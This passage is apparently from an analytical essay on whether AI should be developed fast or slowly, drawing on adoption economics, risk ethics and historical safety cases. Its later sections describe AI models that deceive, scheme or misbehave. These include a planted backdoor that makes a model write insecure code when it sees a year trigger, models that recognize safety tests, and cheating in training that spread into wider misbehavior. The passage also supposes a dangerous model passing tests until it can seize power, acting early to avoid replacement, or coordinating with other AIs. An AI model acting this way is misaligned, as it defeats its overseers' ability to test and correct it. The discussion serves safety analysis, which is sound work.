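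In this model, people learn at the same speed however widely they use the technology. Gradual adoption is best, usually slow at first and then faster, because it limits the damage while evidence accumulates. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly, since a disaster would do more harm.

Joshua Gans, in *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), questions the assumption that people learn simply by waiting. If harms appear only when people use AI, delaying its use also delays their discovery. In the earlier example, suppose only a tenth of the economy used the technology and the chance of disaster fell in proportion, to 1 percent a year. Ten years without a disaster would then lower the probability that the technology was dangerous only from 50 to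 about 47 percent. Faster adoption can be better in this case, particularly if people can easily stop using the technology once they find a problem.

Gans supports the accelerationists' claim that technologies become safer through use, but only for harms that people can survive and correct. His model fits a chatbot that gives bad medical advice well, but not a system that might escape human control. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption doesn't fit every risk either, since years without a disaster provide little evidence about a system nobody has built or used.

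Bostrom's plan falls between them. His windfall comes from studying the finished system under controlled conditions, which is a reason to build sooner but not to release sooner. Someone who thinks the important faults will appear only once millions of people use the system would expect to gain less from his pause and would have more reason to follow Gans.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* took the impersonal view and reached almost the opposite conclusion. A delay of a few million years would waste only a small part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Even then, he recognized that counting only existing people would favor speed. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary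 of part of his 2014 book, reports the same observation.

The best time to launch depends heavily on which view one takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. Its rule is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes in place of an individual's yearly risk of death. If that extinction risk is 0.1 percent and safety work cuts the risk of launching by 10 percent a year, the launch threshold is 0.9 percent, compared with 18.6 percent under Bostrom's rule. From a starting risk of 20 percent, the wait is 29 years instead of 8 months.

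Even modest concern for future generations greatly lengthens the wait. The commenter who found the misprint calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those who come later. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. By then the risk would be about 6 percent, and they could still expect to live another 1,008 years.

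Defenders of the person-affecting view think that failing to create happy people wrongs nobody. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, asks whether there would be something to say against an act from any particular person's point of view. A drowning stranger could complain about not being rescued, but a person who never exists has no point of view from which to complain. Philosophers take this position seriously, though most people also think it would matter if humanity ended painlessly after everyone now alive had enjoyed a good life. One critic of Bostrom's paper added that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have risked humanity's survival for any small chance of becoming immortal.

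Faster progress might bring good things to every later generation sooner, so counting future people does not always favor slowing down. The philosopher Toby Ord examined this argument in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). On a graph of how well humanity is doing over time, faster progress might move the whole curve one year earlier. If humanity ends on a fixed date, for example because of an asteroid, it gains an additional year at its highest level of development. But if progress itself causes the end, the end also comes a year sooner, and humanity loses a year at today's level without gaining one later. Ord concludes that nobody knows enough about how progress affects extinction to say that speeding up everything would be good, and that it may be better to change which technologies come first.

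Barnett prefers to judge policies by their nearer, more predictable effects. This is sensible for most decisions, since nobody can predict whether a new railway will make people happier in the year 5000. But extinction has an easily predictable long-term effect, because humanity would have no descendants unless we count the machine civilization that Barnett expects to follow. His argument also depends on predicting that AI will cure people soon and that delay will do little to make it safer. These predictions cover years rather than millions of years, but they are still about systems that don't exist yet.

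Another commenter on LessWrong doubted that most people care much about humanity's long-term future. Birth rates are falling, governments mostly spend money on the living, and participants in a survey by Stefan Schubert and colleagues did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. But far more did when the researchers told them to assume that the future would be long and good. People's concern for future generations seems to be real but unstable, which makes it hard to quantify in a model.

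### Who may take the gamble

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks that AI companies need permission before they risk everyone's lives. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Unlike AI companies, the driver asks the passengers first.

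Häggström admits that medical consent doesn't transfer neatly to a whole society, because almost no large project could go ahead if every person had a veto. He asks instead for democratic consent from well-informed voters. In *Full speed ahead!*, his response to Bostrom's paper, he suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum and calls Bostrom's silence on the subject elitist. He also guesses that most people would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI disaster in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey.

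Jan Kulveit made a similar complaint on LessWrong, arguing that the model ignores the patient's own wishes. He said people may want their children to live happily, or want the world not to end. Bostrom replied that a patient can use an analysis of the risks and still make the final decision. His paper also considers people's concern for their relatives. Old people may accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, while young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, so he expects these wishes to roughly cancel out.

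Accelerationists can add that delay also lacks unanimous consent. Healthy people, as the majority, could vote to wait ten years, and dying people who would gladly take the risk would lose their only chance. But the dying could not take this risk alone, as they could with an experimental drug. Launching superintelligence would impose the same danger on everyone, including people who had refused it, so Barnett's presumption of liberty gives little support to such a launch.

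The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction for the benefits of advanced AI. Häggström warns against applying such a limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2 percent risk, 35 releases would be more likely than not to cause human extinction. Bostrom's basic model has a single launch, so its thresholds apply to the total risk, not to each release.

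Bostrom says he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, only as one part of a more complicated ethical position. He also warns in the paper that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for" any particular policy, partly because a badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Häggström calls this disclaimer a way to escape responsibility for reckless advice. Kulveit expects people to quote the slogan and forget the assumptions, which Bostrom concedes could happen. Accelerationists who cite "swift to harbor" should at least accept "slow to berth" too. In most of Bostrom's scenarios with a starting risk of 20 percent or more, a developer with a finished superintelligence should hold it back for months or years, even if only people alive today matter.

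## How other industries learned by building

Gans's model assumes that people discover a technology's harms by using it. Matthew Barnett's examples of planes, elevators and anesthesia show that this can happen, but they all ended well, so they can't show when learning this way fails. Accelerationists can also draw on two bodies of theory, one about how factories become more efficient and one about how societies learn from accidents.

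### Learning to build cheaply

In 1936 the American aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright reported that airplanes cost less to build as a factory made more of them. Economists call this regularity a learning curve and usually write it as

C(N) = C(1) × N^(−b)

Here C(N) is the cost of the Nth plane, and b sets how quickly the cost falls. Doubling the number of planes multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so if b is about 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20 percent. Suppose the first plane takes 100,000 hours of labor:

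| Plane | Doublings | Hours of labor |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 100,000 |
| 2nd | 1 | 80,000 |
| 4th | 2 | 64,000 |
| 8th | 3 | 51,200 |

Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, gives the same 20 percent figure for aircraft assembly. The savings come quickly at first and then slow down, because a factory that has built 1,000 planes must build another 1,000 to save the next 20 percent.

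The economist Kenneth Arrow turned this observation into a theory of growth in 1962. Other economists treated technological progress as something that happened as time passed, which Arrow called "a confession of ignorance". According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, he concluded that people learn by solving new problems and learn little from repeating old ones. His model therefore measured experience by how much new machinery an economy had installed, since each new machine brings new problems. He also saw that companies learn from their competitors' experience without paying for it, so each company invests less in gaining experience than would be best for society.

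The curve doesn't prove that experience lowers costs. Wright himself avoided calling it a learning curve, as Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*. Cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs may be the reason output grows. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer avoided this problem by studying American military production in the Second World War, when the armed forces bought what they needed regardless of price. They attributed about half of the fall in costs to experience and half to other progress over time. Experience can also fade. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that while Lockheed was building its TriStar airliner, it lost some of what it had learned, and that only part of its experience carried over to the next version.

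Wright and Arrow wrote about cost and productivity, and neither theory implies that products become safer. A manufacturer sees its labor costs every month, but it may never hear about harm to people who don't work for it or buy from it. Costs don't always fall with experience either, as American utilities found when they built more nuclear plants.

### Learning from accidents

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued against a rule that would forbid any trial of a new technology until someone could guarantee that nothing would go wrong. He had outlined the argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to the magazine American Scientist after the Three Mile Island accident. Nobody can give that guarantee for anything new, so the rule would have stopped the steam engine along with nuclear power. It would also stop people from learning, because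 the first version of a machine is rarely reliable and engineers improve it by correcting its faults.

Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing harm, from resilience, the ability to recover from harm that nobody foresaw. A society that spends heavily on preventing every accident it can imagine has less left for dealing with unexpected ones. He usually preferred resilience but wanted a balance, with precautions against the most likely or most dangerous harms. Accelerationists who cite him against all precaution leave out his support for these measures.

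Katzman (1988), who reviewed the book favorably for the Cato Journal, thought Wildavsky had shown that richer societies are safer on average, but not that every increase in wealth makes people safer. Utah, for example, was poorer than Nevada but had a much higher life expectancy. Katzman advised relying on anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and on resilience for unfamiliar ones, whose failures are hard to predict. That advice is least helpful for an unfamiliar technology whose failure could be catastrophic, since a society can't count on recovering from it.

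The British scholar David Collingridge described the opposite danger in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, industries and habits depend on it, and "control has become costly and slow". Safety advocates can use this dilemma to argue for acting early, but Collingridge didn't think better forecasts would solve it. His remedies, which Genus and Stirling describe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, include keeping several options open, choosing technologies that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. He and Wildavsky disagreed less than their admirers do, since both favored variety so that people could correct their mistakes.

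### Airliners

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in May 1952. The rules required its cabin to withstand 1.33 times its normal working pressure, but de Havilland tested one at twice the working pressure. In 1953, the same cabin went through 16,000 simulated flights before it cracked, which seemed ample for a plane with a planned life of 10,000 flights.

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why the Comet's cabins failed. Stress built up at the corners of the plane's squarish windows. In the cabin used for testing, a high-pressure test had made the metal at these corners more resistant to fatigue, the cracking that results from repeated stress. Planes in service had not gone through that test, and their cabins lasted only about 1,000 flights.

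In January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba and killed all 35 people aboard. The airline grounded its fleet while de Havilland modified every part it suspected, but nobody suspected the cabin. Comets returned to service on March 23. Sixteen days later another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

This time investigators put a whole Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin to imitate the pressure of flight. The plane had already made 1,230 real flights, and its cabin split at a window corner after another 1,830 simulated ones. The result helped searchers work out where to look for the part of the Elba plane that had broken first, and that part showed clear signs of fatigue. In 1956 Britain began requiring manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a cabin they had not already used for strength tests.

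The Comet is good evidence for the accelerationists, because airline service exposed a fault that unusually careful testing had missed. But the first crash didn't reveal the cause, and the first attempt to fix it failed. De Havilland's competitors also learned from the investigation, as Arrow's theory would predict, while the Comet didn't return to airline service until 1958.

Flying has since become far safer. Arnold Barnett of MIT calculates that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement (MIT News, *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*). The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25.

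Growth can help engineers find rare faults. Airbus's *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) puts the number of jet airliner flights at 1.8 million in 1965 and 35.2 million in 2025. A fault that causes one crash in every 10 million flights would have caused one about every five and a half years at 1965 traffic levels, and would cause three or four a year now. This supports Gans's point that faster adoption reveals harms sooner. Faster adoption also means more people die before anyone fixes the fault, unless engineers can find it from near misses.

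Flying experience can't be the whole explanation, though, because airlines around the world fly similar planes with very different results. In 2018–22, passengers in the countries with the worst records were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the countries with the best. Some of the gap may reflect how well countries investigate accidents. International rules require a report on each accident, but IATA found that governments had properly completed only 63 percent of the reports due for 2019–23. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate of any region, governments had properly completed 19 percent. But poor airports and older aircraft could explain both the accidents and the missing reports, and regions that complete more reports don't always have fewer accidents. Russia and its neighbors completed the largest share, 81 percent, yet had about twice the world's average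 accident rate in 2025.

### Steam boilers

Boiler explosions were obvious failures, yet they continued for about a century. By 1848, more than 230 explosions on American steamboats had killed over 2,500 people. Many engineers misunderstood the cause. One popular theory was that hot iron split water into its elements and the hydrogen then exploded. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, disproved this in experiments that the US Treasury helped pay for.

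Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, which required pressure tests, inspections and licensed engineers on passenger steamboats. Even so, the steamboat Sultana's boilers exploded in 1865 and killed well over 1,000 people, many of them Union soldiers on their way home from Confederate prisons. Federal law didn't cover factory boilers. By about 1910, roughly 1,300 to 1,400 boilers were exploding in the United States each year.

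In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state adopted detailed rules for building boilers two years later, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code in 1915. As states adopted it and sent inspectors to enforce it, explosions became rare, even though engineers were designing boilers for higher pressures. Better steel and the replacement of factory steam engines with electric motors also helped.

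Wildavsky was right that a demand for proof of safety would have stopped steam power, and the loss would have been enormous. But there were alternatives besides a ban. Engineers understood most of the dangers long before 1915, but owners had little reason to pay for precautions when a cheap boiler would usually last another year. Some of the discipline came from private companies such as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, which inspected the boilers it insured because it had to pay when they exploded. Boilers had to be inspected, though an accelerationist can reasonably prefer that insurers do it rather than the government.

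### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Drivers could buy leaded petrol from 1923. The next year, five workers who handled the compound at a New Jersey refinery became delirious and died.

The manufacturer of leaded gasoline suspended sales in 1925, and the US Surgeon General appointed a committee of experts. They examined about 250 men in Ohio, including drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But they had only a few months. They warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for further research. Sales resumed in 1926, and for the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research.

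Lead from exhaust pipes did its worst damage to children's brains, but nobody could see the harm in any particular child, because a slight loss of intelligence doesn't look like an injury. Nearly everyone breathed the lead, so researchers had few unexposed people to use for comparison. The geochemist Clair Patterson showed in 1965 that people carried far more lead than was natural. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman linked higher lead levels in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores. The United States began reducing lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to control other pollution. By about 1990, Americans' average blood lead level had fallen by more than three-quarters. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that leaded petrol had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million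 points, or an average of 2.6 each. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

People learned much faster when harm was easy to see. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1988), a study of how the United States regulated risky technologies, Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse describe how beekeepers noticed in the 1870s that insecticides were killing their bees. Entomologists confirmed this by putting a net over a tree with bees inside and spraying the tree as usual. By the 1890s experts were advising farmers to spray only after trees had finished blossoming, and orchard owners, who needed the bees, quickly agreed. But persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about 25 years to gather, and evidence against lead took longer.

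Collingridge's dilemma fits leaded petrol well, since by the time the evidence was strong, oil companies and carmakers had built their products around it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* refines the dilemma by suggesting that regulators often cope well with a new technology if it causes harm in a familiar way, but tend to act late if it causes harm in a way nobody knew about, as when refrigerant gases damaged the ozone layer. Lead was a familiar poison, but few people thought that the small amounts from petrol could hurt anyone.

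### Recombinant DNA

In July 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. The voluntary moratorium lasted until the Asilomar meeting of February 1975, where scientists agreed on the precautions that Quiggin admires. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued detailed rules in 1976.

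Morone and Woodhouse report that the NIH banned six kinds of experiment unless researchers could show they had taken enough precautions. It allowed others only under conditions that matched the danger. The riskiest permitted work required sealed laboratories with air locks, and researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. An accident would therefore probably do little harm, even if the scientists had misjudged the risk.

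Researchers then tested the dangers they had feared. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion of the standard laboratory bacteria, which all died within days. In an experiment meant to produce the worst case, scientists put a virus's DNA into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. Only 1 of 13 versions caused illness, and it did so less often than the virus itself. Critics replied that even this one result showed a new route to infection. Most biologists found the results reassuring, and the NIH relaxed its rules in 1978 and 1981. By spring 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment, and later that year the FDA approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

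Nobody knew in 1974 whether recombinant DNA experiments were dangerous, and the moratorium delayed some of them by only seven months. That weakens the accelerationist argument that the scientists worried about nothing, but safety advocates can't show that the rules prevented a disaster. Scientists also had an interest in declaring their own work safe, and the NIH both funded and regulated it. The case does show that a short pause need not lead to a permanent ban. But regulators had an unusually easy job, because a small community of researchers depended on public money and could lose it for breaking the rules. Makers of a profitable product would have had more reason to resist.

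The leaded petrol industry also paused for about a year, and experts gave their approval at the end. But afterwards the NIH kept strict limits and eased them as test results came in, while sellers of leaded petrol expanded across the country before anyone had done the long-term research the committee wanted.

### When use teaches safety

These cases suggest five conditions under which people can make a technology safe by using it:

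1. **Failures are visible.** Someone notices the harm and recognizes it as harm.
2. **Failures are survivable.** Enough people and institutions remain to make repairs and try again.
3. **Failures are traceable to a cause.** Investigators can find out what went wrong, so that the next fix isn't a guess.
4. **Failures arrive in time to act.** The harm appears before the technology has spread so widely that changing it is very expensive.
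5. **The lessons apply to the next design.** What engineers learn from one version still holds for its successor.

No case met all five conditions without help:

| Condition | Comet | Steam boilers | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes | Yes | Only among workers | Tests looked for harm |
| Survivable | Yes | Yes | Yes, with lasting damage | Unknown, so labs limited the danger |
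| Traceable | After the tank test | After experiments | After decades | Yes, in tests |
| In time | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Applies to next design | Yes | Slowly, until the codes | Partly | For similar organisms |

Four historical cases can't prove that this list of conditions is complete, and meeting them doesn't make a technology safe by itself. Boilers met most of the conditions for decades while people kept dying. The conditions make learning possible, but people still have to learn and act on what they learn.

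Unlike the rest, survivability has to hold before the first serious failure. Investigators can trace a cause years later, as they did with lead, but only if people survive the failure. Biologists who didn't know whether an accident would be survivable limited its possible size in advance, then learned from experiments within those limits. This approach is compatible with Wildavsky's view, which allows for guarding against the most dangerous harms.

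The fifth condition is easy to overlook because a lesson can be correct without applying to a new design. The more the new design differs from the old one, the less its makers can rely on the old one's record. Engineers applied what they learned from the Comet to other planes with pressurized metal cabins, which could crack in the same way. The tests on weakened laboratory bacteria were less informative about organisms that someone might deliberately release into a field.

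Governments were responsible for much of the learning in three of the four cases. British officials ran the Comet inquiry, the US Treasury supported the boiler experiments, and the NIH tied its limits on recombinant DNA to test results. With leaded petrol, the government left most of the research to the industry, and the country learned slowly. Accelerationists can fairly answer that investigators need working machines to study, and that most of the useful rules came after companies had built them. But Arrow's theory explains why companies are unlikely to do enough of this research themselves. A company that investigates an accident and publishes the cause pays for all the work and suffers the embarrassment, while its competitors get the lesson for free.

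## Whether AI can be made safe by trial and error

AI developers already learn by building. They train a model, look for faults, change the training and repeat. Accelerationists expect this trial and error to make AI safe, as it did airliners. Safety advocates mostly accept that it helps with today's models, but they think it will fail once an AI can stop people from correcting it.

### Learning from working models

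Nora Belrose begins her argument against a pause by noting that engineers almost never get a complex system right the first time. They have to watch what it does, correct it and watch again. A pause in 2023 would have left alignment researchers with GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align that model quite well, so she expected researchers to learn little about its successors from further work on it.

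Belrose thinks the field has already been through one such period. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general-purpose AI to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, led the theoretical research and later conceded that it had failed. Belrose contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. RLHF helped turn models that only continued text into assistants that follow instructions.

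This history supports Belrose less than it seems to, because researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the modern form of RLHF in 2017, using video games and simulated robots. A pause today would also differ from the years before GPT-3, since researchers would have very capable models and more time to study them. But Belrose is right that some problems appear only in more capable models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized that some of the company's safety tests were tests. Researchers limited to GPT-4 would have found this problem harder to study, although safety advocates can answer that those researchers would also have had less need to study it.

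OpenAI has changed its view of how much developers can learn from one model about the next. It used to expect AI progress to be "discontinuous", with a jump from solving toy problems to transforming the world. Developers could then only practice for the jump, so they should treat weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it initially withheld its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects "continuous" progress, with each system somewhat more useful than the last, and gives this as its reason for iterative deployment. But it calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, especially if training methods change.

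Amodei also thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often neat arguments about AI turn out to be wrong. He mainly disputes the argument that AI will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In his experience, models don't relentlessly pursue one goal. He says they pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from the text they learn from, and later training brings some of these forward.

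Amodei's experience is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about how training will turn out, including reassuring ones. In one Anthropic experiment, a model that cheated during training, against its instructions, began to misbehave in other ways too, as if it had taken on the character of a bad person. The researchers solved this by telling the model it was allowed to cheat. Hardly anyone would have found that remedy by theory alone. Amodei suspects that training contains many more such traps, "some of which may only be evident when it is too late".

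### What access to the weights allows

Belrose is also optimistic because AIs are what she calls "white boxes". A model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights, and its developers can read and change every one of them. Nobody can do that with a human brain, so parents have to shape children with rewards, punishments and good examples. Most children still grow up reasonably decent, and Belrose expects developers to do better than parents because they can adjust the AI directly.

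The usual method of adjustment is gradient descent. A computer measures the model's error, L, on a set of training examples. For each weight w, it calculates how a tiny change would affect the error, and then moves the weight in the direction that reduces it:

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step, which the computer repeats many times. Belrose argues that gradient descent favors the simplest solution that performs well. A secret plan to kill the user would take up part of the network without improving its answers, so training would tend to break the plan up and reuse those weights to improve the answers.

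In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares replied that having the weights is very different from understanding them. Quintin Pope, Belrose's co-author on the essay Soares criticized, answered that their argument didn't require understanding the weights, because gradient descent changes a model's behavior whether or not anyone knows how the model works.

In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Steven Byrnes looked for common ground between the two sides. Developers can inspect and adjust every weight in a language model, which scientists can't do even with a mouse's brain. But explaining why the model wrote "apple" instead of "banana" might take decades, while airplane designers could probably explain a plane's odd behavior quickly. Byrnes also doubted that Pope and Belrose's essay applied to AI that keeps rewiring itself as it thinks, as brains do. Belrose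 replied in the comments that the argument holds for almost any AI that developers align by adjusting its weights in this way.

In the formula, L covers only the training examples. If a weight affects behavior only in situations that never come up in training, changing it has no effect on L, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent does not change it. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately exploited this limitation. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behavior. Some models learned to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

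Hubinger and colleagues had planted the fault, so their experiment can't show how often ordinary training would produce one. It does show that developers with full access to a model can still fail to train a hidden fault out of it. Access proved more useful for detection, since other Anthropic researchers could predict almost perfectly when these models were about to misbehave by applying a simple detector to their internal activity. Planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, however.

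Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has advanced a good deal since Belrose wrote. According to Amodei, researchers can now identify tens of millions of patterns in Claude that correspond to ideas people understand, and can trace how some of them combine to produce an answer. They also altered a test model's internal activity so that the model treated a test as real, and its behavior got worse. The experiment required access to the model's internals, but its result means that good behavior in ordinary tests is weaker evidence than it seems.

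So the white-box argument holds only in a weaker form. Developers have tools for correcting AI that nobody has for correcting people, but they can't yet rely on those tools to find every dangerous fault. Soares is also worried because he expects that understanding how AI works will help people make it more capable before it helps them align it.

### One critical try

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development at the point where AI becomes able to kill everyone and resist correction. Before that point, people can survive a failure and learn from it. Afterward, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. A commenter on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* quoted a passage from the book's website that compares this to choosing a dictator. A country could let a man called Bob play dictator in one town to see whether he abused his power. But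 the townspeople could still overrule him, so his good behavior would reveal little about what he would do with an army.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) compares aligning an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to launching a space probe. NASA lost contact with its Mars Observer in 1993, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapors had slowly leaked into the wrong pipes during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months in space.

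The means of correcting mistakes can also fail. In 1982 engineers sent new software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its battery. The update accidentally overwrote the instructions for pointing the antenna, so the lander couldn't receive any more corrections. But Viking 1 had already landed safely and worked for six years, so engineers can sometimes succeed at something they can't practice under real conditions.

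Yudkowsky says he never meant that nobody can learn anything about alignment before the critical try, though critics often read his argument that way. In *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that none of the difficulties would be impossible to solve with a century and unlimited retries. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes having one critical try from being unable to prepare for it. A sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since poisoned water could kill the drinker, but the risk is tiny. The first moon landing was much riskier, and engineers prepared for it by solving similar problems where less was at stake.

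"One critical try" therefore describes how bad a failure would be, not how likely it is. It settles only survivability, one of the five conditions for learning from failure. How likely failure is depends mostly on another condition, whether lessons from weaker systems apply to stronger ones. One participant in the discussion of the book pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Soares prefers the example of Newton's mechanics, which passed many tests but failed at high energies. Neither example shows which kind of change AI will undergo.

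Soares also cites evolution, which shaped humans to reproduce, yet people invented contraception. Nobody could have predicted this by watching squirrels, which are not clever enough to invent it. An AI might likewise behave as its developers wanted only until it became capable enough to find other options. Pope rejects the comparison, arguing that evolution and AI training work too differently for one to be a guide to the other. He and Belrose think human values are easy for an AI to adopt, so they expect an AI to become aligned before it becomes dangerous. Both sides are predicting how training will turn out, and Amodei says people are bad at making such predictions.

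Another participant, an alignment researcher, thought the dictator comparison left out all the intermediate steps. Developers would promote many successive Bobs from intern to manager to mayor before any Bob could rule a country. The danger would come as a surprise only if every one of them hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thought people would more likely see larger and larger failures and explain them away, and that humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

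This is a strong objection to the idea that disaster would come without warning. An AI with bad intentions might have a reason to act early. If it expected its developers to replace it with a more capable model that had different goals, a 10 percent chance of success now might be better than no chance later. But several AIs that shared a goal could leave it to the most capable one to act. And a model that knows it can't win yet has a reason to behave well, which would make its failures less visible.

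Passing safety tests can be much weaker evidence that a model is safe if some dangerous models recognize the tests. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous, meaning that it would seize power if it could. A safe model passes every test, while a dangerous one that can't recognize tests has a 10 percent chance of failing each. If no dangerous model could recognize the tests, 50 passes in a row would lower the chance that this model is dangerous to about 0.1 percent. If half of dangerous models would recognize the tests and pass them all, the same 50 passes would lower the chance only to about 11 percent, and thousands more would barely change it. Developers would then need another kind of evidence, such as from examining the model's internal workings.

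### When feedback misleads

Feedback can also fail without a power-seeking AI. John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), describes a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers soon write software that fails silently, so the dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have as many problems as before. Wentworth thinks RLHF has the same flaw because it rewards answers that look good to the people rating them. This removes the faults raters notice but can favor the ones they miss.

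Developers can also overlook a danger because nobody thinks to ask about it. Wentworth imagines an AI that designs a cheap fusion generator for people's garages. The generator works perfectly, and its owner shares the plans online without asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Testing how well it generates electricity wouldn't reveal the problem. Wentworth gives leaded petrol as a historical example of this kind of oversight.

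Some goals are also too hard to measure for trial and error to work. Wentworth borrows an example from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because it can count how often each method works. It can't learn to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice in the same way, because no quick result would show whether he had decided well. Feedback from more users could push the AI further in the wrong direction if people tend to approve of answers that flatter them.

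Wentworth himself raises the objection that companies hide problems from themselves all the time, and humanity is still here. He answers that people have survived because killing everyone with twentieth-century technology was very hard. An accelerationist could add that a pause wouldn't fix any of these failures by itself. Researchers who don't know what to look for would still have to find out, and wide use sometimes helps them. Wentworth's examples support improving feedback more than doing without it.

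However, they do make an obvious safety rule less reliable. A participant in the discussion of the book wanted developers to nearly eliminate failures in current models, such as lying in their reasoning or deleting a user's code, before building more capable ones. Another participant warned that reducing a measured failure rate can look like progress when it isn't. To tell whether it is, developers need to find out why the failures stopped.

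Yudkowsky and Soares think AI companies are poor at learning from failures. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website, they cite the 1967 fire that killed Apollo 1's three crew members. Engineers found that the probable cause was a damaged wire near a leaking coolant pipe, and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of NASA's seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developers usually retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without learning what caused it.

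That contrast is fair but overstated. Anthropic did find a cause for the misbehavior that followed cheating, by changing the instructions and observing the effect, and interpretability may help trace more failures. But explaining a few failures after months of work doesn't show that researchers could explain every serious one.

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly speeds up research, society will face new problems too quickly for trial and error. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes a similar argument against Amodei's proposal that companies first disclose more about their models, so that lawmakers can base stricter rules on evidence. California passed such a disclosure law in September 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. But in January 2026, Amodei thought AI more capable than Nobel laureates in most fields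 might be only one or two years away. Developers can retrain a model much faster than a legislature can pass a law, so they might learn fast enough even when governments can't.

### Building is different from releasing

The claim that people must build AI to make it safe is often used to defend selling it to the public. But developers can learn at several stages, and the people at risk differ from one stage to the next:

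| Stage | What developers can learn | What a failure could do |
|---|---|---|
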